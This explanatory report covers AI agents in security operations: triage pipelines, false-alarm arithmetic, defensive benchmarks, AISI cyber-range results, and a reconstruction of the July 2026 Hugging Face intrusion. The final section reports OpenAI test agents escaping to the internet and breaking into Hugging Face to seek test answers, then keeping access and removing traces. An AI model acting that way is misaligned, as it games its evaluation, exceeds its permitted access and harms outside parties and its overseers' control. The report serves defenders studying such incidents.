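# AI agents that detect intrusions, and trusted-access programmes for cyber defenders

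## Background on intrusion detection, AI agents and dual-use models

Intrusion detection means watching computers, networks and accounts for signs of unauthorised use. Security teams do this by reading telemetry, the records these systems produce of their own activity, such as who logged in, which program started and which machines connected to each other. Any sizeable company produces far more telemetry than people can read, and companies have begun to hand much of the reading to AI agents. Intrusions are especially serious at a platform operator, a company whose infrastructure stores or runs other people's code, data or models, because one intruder may reach many customers' property at once.

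A model that is good at cyber defence is also good at some of an attacker's work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that the capabilities which help defenders find weaknesses and respond faster also help malicious actors attack at larger scale and with less skill. Such capabilities are called dual-use, and a dual-use request is one that a defender and an attacker could both plausibly make. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real ones. The same findings would have been useful to an intruder with access to the platform. Developers therefore restrict what their most capable models will do for the public, and some run trusted-access programmes, which give verified users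 a more capable or less restricted model.

### One intrusion, step by step

An employee at a company that hosts software projects for its customers might open an attachment in a convincing email and start an attacker's program on their laptop. The mail system would record the sender and the file. Endpoint protection, the software that watches an individual machine for malicious behaviour, would record a document viewer launching something that document viewers rarely launch. The network equipment would record the laptop contacting an address that nobody in the company had contacted before. If the attacker had instead come in through an unpatched flaw in a public server, the traces would be odd requests in the web server's log and then an unexpected program on the server.

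Attackers seldom want only one laptop, so they next look for credentials: passwords, keys and the digital tokens that keep a user logged in. Some credentials belong to people and others to software. A program that copies backups every night, for example, needs its own account, but no user is there to notice a strange login. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis of a July 2026 breach, attributes most of the intruder's progress after entry to exposed service credentials of this kind. An attacker with a valid credential can log in instead of breaking in. The telemetry then shows a successful login, and only its context is wrong, such as the machine or the hour.

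The intruder then spreads from one compromised system to others, which is called lateral movement. This produces logins between machines that have never connected before, and administrative tools running under accounts that do not normally use them. These traces are the hardest to interpret because a system administrator's routine work leaves very similar ones.

Finally, the attacker reaches a database or file store, copies the data and sends it out. A burst of database reads and a large outbound transfer are much easier to spot than a single odd login, but by then the data may be gone. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the signs of an incident may grow more obvious later in an attack, while its scope and impact also grow.

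The file in the email and the unfamiliar address are each an indicator of compromise, a trace that shows an intruder was present. Both are specific enough that a team can search every other machine for them. But attackers can easily change addresses and files, and a login with a stolen password leaves no strange file. To catch these intrusions, someone has to compare the laptop's odd program, the login at two in the morning and the outbound transfer, and those three records are usually in three different systems.

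### From alert to recovery

Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence on a computing system, such as a software update or a break-in. They define an incident more narrowly, as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. Security teams spend most of their day working out which events are incidents.

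The process starts with software that collects logs in one place, compares them with known patterns and raises an alert when something matches. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to rely on this filtering because the volume is too great for people to review, and to tune it until false alarms and missed attacks both fall to an acceptable level. Tuning is a compromise, because a rule that flags every late-night login catches intruders who log in at night but also flags engineers who are working late.

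The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts to investigate and in what order. The NIST guide warns against handling them first come, first served. It suggests ranking them by factors such as how critical the affected machine is, how far the intruder seems to have got and how hard recovery would be. An alert on the backup server may therefore be investigated before forty earlier alerts on laptops.

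In the investigation, analysts work out the sequence of events, which machines were involved at each point, and the root cause. They also estimate the size of the incident, which Nelson and colleagues count among the hardest parts of the job. If a team cleans a compromised laptop but doesn't check the two servers the attacker reached from it, the attacker still has access while the team believes the incident is over.

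Containment means cutting off the intruder, for example by isolating machines or revoking credentials. It disrupts any useful work the isolated machines were doing, and it alerts the attacker that someone has noticed. Some teams delay containment to watch the intruder and gather evidence. The NIST guide describes this as a possible but dangerous strategy, because the attacker may use the time to get further, and recommends discussing it with lawyers first. After containment, the team removes whatever the intruder left behind and closes the way in. During recovery, the team returns to normal operation by restoring from clean backups, rebuilding systems, changing passwords, and checking that the restored machines are not infected.

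Incident response is the whole sequence from investigation to recovery. When NIST published the previous version of its incident response guide in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### Agents, and the models inside them

The programmer Simon Willison defines an AI agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). Willison explains that the model requests an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next request. The loop ends when a stopping condition is met. Either a person or another model may set the goal.

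In the company example above, the agent's goal might be to decide whether the two o'clock login was legitimate. The agent retrieves the account's login history, finds a machine it doesn't recognise, checks what that machine did in the previous hour, and continues until it can close the alert or pass it to a person. What the agent can do depends heavily on its tools. With read access to logs, it can only investigate. If the team also gives it a tool that disables accounts, it can contain an intrusion, but it can also lock out the wrong person. The definition also fits an attacker's agent, which has different tools and a different goal.

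A hosted model runs on machines belonging to its developer or a cloud company, which sets rules for its use and can block requests or close an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees the requests. This suits defenders who would rather not send evidence full of customers' data to another firm. It also suits attackers, because no provider can block their requests or close their account.

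Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI measured the lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and reported in July 2026 that it had narrowed. Open-weight models can also be very cheap. According to The Decoder's coverage of the same research, one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

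Developers of hosted models use two layers of safeguards, which people often conflate. A trained refusal is the model's learned tendency to decline a request. Developers can adjust the strength of this tendency. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A safeguard classifier is a separate system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks some of them, whether or not the model would have refused. A provider can relax a classifier for one customer without changing the model. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell which layer produced it.

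An open-weight model runs without a classifier unless the user installs one. Its trained refusals are included in the download, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken those refusals with further training. The restrictions therefore limit users of hosted models the most, and many of those users are defenders.

### Two kinds of third party

"Third-party infrastructure" has two meanings in this field. In one, the third party is a platform operator, which runs and guards the machines that hold its customers' code or data. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who obtains administrative credentials at a software provider and endangers the data of all its customers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems.

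The phrase can also mean systems that an attack passes through but that belong to neither the attacker nor the victim. The April 2026 notices from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) include one on Russian state hackers who hijack vulnerable routers and another on the covert networks that China-linked groups use to hide their activity. Attackers can also use such systems without breaking into them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion lists public web services, such as sites for sharing code snippets, that the intruding agent used without compromising the services or anyone's account on them.

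Telemetry is harder for the victim to interpret when an attack comes through a stranger's router or a popular website, because the log shows that intermediary's address. Blocking the address may cut off innocent users while the attacker moves to another one. The router's owner may not know it is being used in an attack. The NIST guide recommends that every organisation give outsiders a way to report that one of its systems is attacking them, and that it take such reports seriously. This is especially important for platform operators, because the attacking system can be a machine rented by a customer.

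### Why hours matter now

AISI tests what models can do in an attack by giving them a target inside a cyber range, which is a simulated company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step range named The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the new range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

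On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two models had solved Zero Energy, a simulation of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The firm has separate corporate, management and research domains, and the builders did not plant a route through them. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

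Those hours should be compared with the time that alert, triage and investigation take. A run of median length that began at six on a Friday evening would end before half past nine on Saturday morning, and a company whose analysts work office hours would not find out until Monday.

The conditions of the test favoured the models, however, and some of them matter a great deal:

- The network had automated endpoint protection but no active defenders, human or AI, so nobody investigated anything or cut anyone off.
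- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions.
- A setup error in a router let the models reach internal services from the start, though they still had no login credentials.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly with the simulation, and the machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards.

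Because of the setup error, the result provides little evidence about the first step of an intrusion, getting in from outside. It measures the next stage, in which an intruder with a foothold but no password tries to gain control. This is still bad news for defenders, since a single careless click can give an intruder that foothold. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The simulated network was also smaller and tidier than a real company's, with no cloud services or actual users. It is hard to say whether this made the test easier or harder than a real intrusion, because a real network has more to search through but also more forgotten machines to exploit.

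The largest gap in these tests is the absence of defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that he added that detection helps only if defenders react in time. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could well improve the results.

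Safeguards currently restrict public use of the Astra models, but this protection may be short-lived. Help Net Security quotes Haigh's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, which would put comparable abilities into downloadable models during 2027. AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability, so the date is uncertain. If Haigh is roughly right, defenders have six months or less before an attacker can run a model this capable without a provider monitoring its use.

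## How AI agents sort security logs and raise an alarm

A large company's machines produce millions of records a day, and an intruder may account for only a few dozen of them. Security teams search for those records in stages, each of which passes on fewer records than it received. An AI agent usually works in the middle, after software that is cheaper to run has discarded most of the records and before anyone calls an engineer.

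### The triage pipeline

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Records from machines, networks and accounts | One searchable store with common field names |
| Filtering | Every stored record | Alerts: records that match a rule or look unusual |
| Reading by a model | One alert, plus related records that the agent retrieves | A decision to close or escalate, with evidence |
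| Correlation | Escalated alerts from all systems | Groups of alerts about the same machine or account |
| Paging | Ranked groups | A message to the person on call |

Logs from different systems often use different names for the same user. Collection software converts the logs to a common form, so that one search finds a user's activity across all the systems. Later stages can't find anything the company didn't collect.

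Filtering uses detection rules and anomaly scores. A detection rule is a condition that somebody wrote in advance, such as a web server starting a command shell. An anomaly score measures how far a record departs from normal behaviour for that machine or account, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Both methods are cheap enough to run on every record, but language models are not. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage agent that costs about $0.11 per alert, so running it on a million records a day would cost about $109,000 daily. The drawback of filtering first is that the agent never starts an investigation from a record that matched no rule and looked normal.

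An alert contains very little information on its own, so most of the work of investigating it is finding context. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the lookups that analysts at one university had to make. An analyst checks the reputation of the outside address, finds the internal address that contacted it, works out which device held that address at the time, and identifies the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, which suits an agent working in a loop. Banstola and colleagues built an agent that makes these lookups with read-only tools and drafts a report for the analyst. Some of the text an agent reads at this stage comes from the attacker, who can plant instructions in it.

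Correlation brings together alerts that look harmless separately, such as those from the odd login, the unfamiliar program and the outbound transfer in the earlier example. Some systems correlate before a model reads anything. Microsoft's agent, which Freitas and Gharib (2026) describe in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, starts from a group of alerts that other software has already linked, and looks for parts of the attack that those alerts missed:

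1. A model chooses which tables of telemetry to search and how far back to go. The median is six tables.
2. The software retrieves records that mention the users, devices and addresses involved, and summarises the repetitive ones. It then searches again around any new users or devices that look relevant. The median is 3,456 rows before summarising and 887 after.
3. The model proposes explanations for the activity, including innocent ones, and looks for evidence for and against each. The software hides the original alerts during this search so that they don't bias the model towards finding an attack.
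4. If the model finds malicious activity that the original alerts didn't cover, it writes a new alert. The software suppresses any alert that lacks evidence or repeats an existing one.

Investigating one incident takes a median of 28 minutes and costs a median of $2.04 in model fees. Retrieving and arranging the records takes 89% of the time, so a faster model would barely shorten the investigation. Even so, 28 minutes is short compared with the fastest attack on AISI's simulated network, which took five hours.

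The last stage is deciding whether to notify someone immediately. Most alerts can wait until morning, but an intruder moving between servers needs an urgent response. After model-based triage and correlation revealed the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Why most flagged events are false alarms

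An example shows why the pipeline needs so many stages. Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, and 100 of them belong to an intruder. Its filter flags 99% of the intruder's events (its recall) and 0.1% of all other events (its false-alarm rate).

The filter flags 99 of the intruder's events and 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only about 9% of the 1,099 flagged events are the intruder's, so even with this excellent filter, about ten of every eleven alerts an analyst opens are false alarms. Better recall would hardly help, because the filter misses only one of the intruder's events. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the intruder's share of flagged events to about half.

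Grouping the flags by machine helps even more. Suppose the company has 10,000 machines with 100 events each, and the intruder's events are on five of them, 20 on each. The team now raises an alarm only when a machine gets at least three flags in a day. The intruder's machines get about 20 flags each, so they almost always reach that threshold. A clean machine gets 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 flags on average.

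If false alarms occur independently of each other, the number on a clean machine follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of exactly *k* flags is e^(−0.1) × 0.1^*k* / *k*!, which gives:

- no flags: 0.904837
- one flag: 0.090484
- two flags: 0.004524

These add up to 0.999845, so the probability of three or more is 0.000155. Across 9,995 clean machines, that is about 1.5 false alarms a day. The team therefore investigates about 6.5 machines, of which five (roughly 76%) are compromised.

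Grouping works without improving the filter itself, because the intruder's events are concentrated on a few machines. False alarms also cluster in practice, although the calculation assumes they are scattered at random. Tsegai and colleagues note that detection rules fire repeatedly on common patterns. In their test data, one rule for successful mail logins produced 433 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and three rules together produced 96%.

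A mail program that keeps reconnecting could easily put ten flags on one clean machine. If a tenth of the 1,000 false alarms came in bursts of ten, about ten more clean machines would cross the threshold, and the share of machines above it that were compromised would fall from 76% to about 31%. If all the false alarms came in such bursts, 100 clean machines would cross the threshold and the share would fall to about 5%, worse than the 9% the team started with.

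A team can reduce the problem by counting how many different rules a machine has set off, ignoring repeats. This method fails when one software update sets off several rules on every machine. A threshold also helps an intruder who spreads activity across many machines. If the same 100 events were spread over 50 machines, two on each, about 45 of those machines would stay below three flags.

### Tests of triage

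A model that reads each alert could remove many of these false alarms, provided it doesn't also dismiss the real ones. Tsegai and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They ran four days of telemetry from a staged attack on a company network through ordinary detection software. An agent received each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and had to search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating it.

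The researchers tried five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which makes up to three searches and decides in a single pass, performed best.

The agents' transcripts suggest that they missed so many attacks because they treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When no search returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made things worse. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

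Tsegai and colleagues then built their own design, AIDA, which missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. In AIDA, an investigator model gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A challenger model looks for flaws in the verdict without seeing the investigator's reasoning, and a judge model makes the decision. The judge's instructions require stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other designs did. If AIDA's error rates carried over to the 1,099 flagged events in the example above, it would pass on about 96 real events and 12 false ones. Nearly 90% of the events that reached an analyst would then be real, at a cost of about $120 a day.

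That is probably optimistic. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from noisy scanning of a web server, and few came from later stages of an intrusion. AIDA missed one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining higher privileges. The researchers had also tuned its instructions on other alerts from the same staged attack, although AIDA later caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a different one. It is unclear how much the argument between models helps. On a smaller set of alerts, the investigator alone scored almost as well, and the difference could have been chance.

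An agent can miss some of an attacker's alerts and still detect the intruder. If an attacker sets off 20 alerts, an agent that dismisses 40% of attack alerts will probably still escalate several. But it could dismiss all 20 for the same reason. The test gives some reason to worry about this, since all five ordinary designs missed the same 26 attack alerts.

Newer models may do better even with a simple design. *SIABench*, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), tests triage on two sets of alerts, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms in both. But half of the 100 alerts in the larger set were real attacks, a far higher share than a security team sees. The two sets together held only 80 false alarms, too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. As the base-rate example shows, that difference matters a great deal at a million events a day.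 Tsegai and colleagues add that SIABench supplies the relevant network recording with each alert, so the agent doesn't have to find it.

### Tests of investigation

Triage ends in a single decision, but an investigator has to follow the intruder across several systems. Researchers have tested models on such investigations, giving them less and less help.

A model gets the most help when it receives all the evidence in advance. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, used 609 multiple-choice questions about logs of malicious programs and 588 about threat reports. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat-report questions correctly, compared with less than 2% for random guessing. The published results predate Claude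 4 and GPT-5, so they reveal little about current models. SentinelOne also objects, in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, that the format leaves out much of an analyst's job, such as handling several alerts and deciding when to escalate.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to find evidence in 57 database tables of telemetry from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. The agent starts from one alert and must answer a question about another part of the attack, such as which account was involved. It can take up to 25 steps, each a database query or a final answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one can still earn partial credit for intermediate findings, with 0.4 for the finding just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on.

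Scores on the 589 test questions rose quickly. GPT-4o averaged 0.293, and Microsoft reported 0.562 for GPT-5 in October 2025. The 2026 version of the paper compares 19 models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 0.606, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.582. Answers can earn partial credit, so 0.606 doesn't mean the model answered 61% of the questions correctly. No scores for models released since then appear to be public.

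*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test that combined the same eight attacks with 15 other recordings, each prepared with clean, noisy and raw logs. The agent had to reconstruct the attacker's actions in order and cite the records that support each one. The best of the six configurations, which included GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2, completed 39.6% of the 849 steps without a failure along the way. In attacks of at least 16 steps, GPT-5.5 came across evidence for 94% of the steps in clean logs, but only 72% in raw ones. Smaller models often failed to use evidence they had already retrieved, while larger models had more trouble putting it in order.

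In threat hunting, the hardest version of this task, the agent has no alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models tested, found 3.8% of those events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attack behaviour, and none came close.

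Simbian, the security company that ran this benchmark, later tested more models, and all 11 failed across more than 880 runs, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 again did best, averaging 46%. That score must be a coarser measure than the share of events found. Opus 4.6 cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Simbian sells AI products for security teams, so it has an interest in showing that a general-purpose model isn't enough.

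None of these published results covers the GPT-6 models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range. The defensive scores come from older models than the latest offensive scores, so comparing the two could make defence look weaker than it is now.

### Agents in working security teams

Agents look more useful in daily work, where they usually start from something suspicious and pass the result to a person. Over 120 days, Microsoft customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from the company's agent, which was then using GPT-4.1, and judged 80.1% correct. Freitas and Gharib attribute most of the false alarms to ambiguous telemetry, legitimate administrative work and unclear customer feedback.

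This figure is far above the 9% in the base-rate example, but the difference isn't all due to the model. The agent examines only incidents that other software has already prioritised, so real attacks are much more common among them than one in 10,000. Customers also graded only some of the alerts, and their grades can't account for attacks the agent missed.

To measure how much the agent misses, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed every alert from one phase of each attack and checked whether the agent could find that activity without them. With GPT-5.4, 97% of the agent's findings were correct, but it recovered only 66% of the removed activity. The agent did better with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4.1, which suggests that the production figures understate what newer models can do. In both evaluations, Microsoft was assessing its own product.

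Banstola and colleagues studied how analysts in a university's security team use such a tool. Over 14 months, two of the researchers worked in the team as analysts and built an agent that runs on the university's own hardware. Other experienced analysts could use it during the last four months. They reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time on each ticket.

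The time saving depends on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and the users were volunteers at a single site. High reuse doesn't prove that the reports were correct, since a busy analyst can copy a mistake. The researchers found that analysts used the agent more when its evidence was easy to check. They added screenshots of each lookup so that an analyst could verify a result without repeating the search.

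Analysts who have only a chatbot tend to use it for smaller jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Banstola et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. About 31% of the queries concerned the meaning of a command, and 22% involved writing or editing text. The survey also cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details.

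### Fixed rules compared with models

Agents often depend on detection rules, which models haven't replaced. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from their database, leaving only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With the alerts alone it rose to 0.459, partly because the researchers had derived the questions from those alerts. The answer key in Simbian's threat-hunting test came from detection rules, so software running those rules would have found the events, almost all of which the best model missed.

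Detection rules are weakest against actions that their writers didn't foresee. Elastic, which sells detection software, argues that this is less of a problem than it seems, even when the attacker is an AI agent. It matched the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion, as described in public accounts, to rules it already offered. Some of these rules fire when a data-processing program starts a command shell. Others detect a program collecting credentials, an account using them in an unusual way, or a connection to an unfamiliar destination.

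Elastic recommends rules that detect outcomes the attacker needs, such as access to credentials, because an attacking agent can easily vary its methods and addresses. It also advises against exempting trusted programs, because an intruder who takes one over acts under its identity.

The argument is plausible, but the mapping is weak evidence that the rules would have stopped the intrusion. Elastic chose the rules after the attack became public, using published reports, and doesn't claim complete coverage. It gives no figures for how often the rules fire on an ordinary day. If they produce hundreds of false alarms, an analyst might well have overlooked the real alert. Elastic recommends adding a language model that groups related alerts into a single account of the attack, which it demonstrated on a replay with mock data.

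Direct comparisons between rules and models are rare. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes one in which a small model caught every attack and fixed rules caught 75%, but the test had only six synthetic alerts, and the rules missed one attack.

Models can also write the detection rules. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on turning threat reports into working rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, at 0.637. A company pays for the model once to write a rule, then can run the rule cheaply on every record. A mistake in the rule also affects every matching record, so the team needs to test the rule on old logs before switching it on.

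## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and how it was detected and reconstructed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on two of the models reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's answers, and broke into its production systems to look for them. Nobody directed the individual steps. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

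Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a long reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613, the same total as in Hugging Face's own replay of the attack, which also shows that activity peaked on the third day.

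| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Reaching the internet and setting up a base on an outside server |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for information and ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, removing traces |

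The campaign lasted four and a half days, but the intruders were inside Hugging Face for only roughly two and a half of them, according to another passage from the reconstruction quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Counting back from the last action, this means they must have got in early on Saturday. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which draws on the attacking side's records, also dates the compromise to between 11 and 13 July.

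### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face's detection worked much like the triage pipeline in the previous section, with a language model sorting the telemetry. Hugging Face says it found the compromise by correlating signals, none of which exposed it alone.

Correlation was important because most of the intruders' actions failed or looked unremarkable. The passages that skybrian quotes describe thousands of weak signals spread across several systems, with the one successful route hidden among the failed attempts. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total, so a team that looked only for data leaving the network would have had very little to find.

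The volume of activity also gave Hugging Face more chances to notice the intrusion. On Saturday the agents averaged more than five actions a minute for 24 hours, faster than any human administrator could sustain. Hatagale recommends alerts for activity at an inhuman pace. However, a platform operator's own software works that fast all day, so such alerts are useful only for accounts and machines that people normally operate by hand.

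The system detected the attack while it was happening, but the warning didn't reach the people on call in time. Accounts differ on why. According to noze's summary of the reconstruction, several layers of security software produced signals, but nothing combined them during the attack. According to Hatagale's reading of the same document, the software did combine the signals into a coherent warning but didn't raise its severity or page anyone.

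Hatagale's reading fits better with Hugging Face's first disclosure, in which the company credits correlation with finding the compromise. The two readings call for different fixes. Hugging Face needed better detection software if the signals were never correlated, or a better rule for deciding what is urgent if they were correlated and the result sat in a queue. In both summaries, the alert's severity was too low.

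Hugging Face disclosed on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July. The intruders' last recorded action that day came after the security team had cut their network access. Most of the attack had already happened by then, since 94% of the recovered actions date from before Monday.

The delay let the intruders extend their access on Saturday evening. According to noze, they had gained full control of a server at 19:53 UTC. At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several internal groups of servers, because a configuration mistake had given one shared account far more access than it needed. According to Hatagale, this came about thirteen hours after the intruders first ran code inside Hugging Face. They remained active for another 39 and a half hours.

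A responder paged when the intruders took over the server would have had almost three hours to act before the intruders obtained the administrator credential. That might have been enough to prevent the worst of the intrusion, but the public accounts don't establish which signals were available at 19:53 or how convincing they were.

This is why Hugging Face sped up its weekend paging. But the change only helps if the software rates a severe signal as severe, and in July it didn't. Hugging Face says it improved both its detection and its alerting, but gives no details. Lowering the threshold for paging would also wake people for more false alarms, and a team woken too often may start to ignore its pager.

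This case isn't enough to judge how good the triage model is. Hugging Face did not name the model or give its false-alarm rate in the disclosure, and one detected intrusion is not evidence about the ones a system misses. Fixed detection rules might also have caught this intrusion, as Elastic later argued.

Hatagale proposes that other companies test their own detection by replaying the recorded actions against their security software and noting the number of the first action that triggers an alert. An alert at action 4,000 would be much more useful than one at action 11,000. Each company should also run the same software on an ordinary day's work to count its false alarms. Hugging Face removed credentials, hostnames and indicators from its public replay, so the replay can test rules about behaviour but not whether a company would have recognised a particular address.

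### Rebuilding 17,613 actions

After the team found the intruders, Hugging Face used analysis agents to reconstruct the attack. The agents went through the full log of the attackers' actions, rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise and listed the credentials involved.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved the most valuable evidence, some of the agents' own logs, from the outside server the agents had used as a base. The logs recorded commands as the agents issued them. The investigators matched the logs with Hugging Face's own records from the machines that process datasets, the software inside those machines and the interface through which other programs use the platform.

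An intruder's log shows what the intruder tried, in order, including attempts that never reached the victim. Investigators need the victim's telemetry to see what its machines did in response. If the intruder's log contains a command to copy a file, for example, they need a record from the server to confirm that it read the file and sent it somewhere.

Hugging Face had a log from the attacker, which few victims will have, and this probably made the reconstruction far easier. In the DiagChain test, models that had only the victim's records failed on most of the steps, including GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used. At Hugging Face, the model could read many of the attacker's commands, and staff could correct it. A company with only its own telemetry is unlikely to get an equally complete account.

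The next step was to group the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each. The replay arranges these in nine phases and two stages, with the first stage outside Hugging Face and the second inside. Grouping makes the record easier to read, but an analyst who spent one minute on each cluster would still need 105 hours, compared with 294 hours at one minute per action.

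Many of the actions were unreadable at first because the intruders had cut much of their data into pieces, encrypted it and compressed it. An ordinary text search of the logs therefore found only part of what they had taken. After hosted models refused much of the analysis, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model worked out how the pieces fitted together, and Hatagale reports that it also recovered the encryption key, which the agents had leaked in their own logs.

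noze gives the result as a proportion: the plain search had found 25% of the secrets, and decoding found four times as many. Most of the newly found secrets were tokens. A team that had relied on the plain search would have had a list of exposed credentials with three quarters of them missing. Some of the missing ones might still have worked after the team thought it had shut the intruders out.

Decoding is a good job for a language model because a person can easily check the answer. Only the right key produces readable commands and working credentials. A model's judgement about what an action achieved is harder to check.

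The last part of the reconstruction was separating genuine impact from decoy activity. Hugging Face says its agents did this, but its disclosure gives no examples of decoys. Another detail of the case shows how an action log can be misread. According to Hatagale, the intruders sent every destructive command to the cloud provider in a test mode, which checks whether a command is permitted but doesn't run it. Someone reading only the command names could wrongly conclude that the intruders had destroyed part of the infrastructure.

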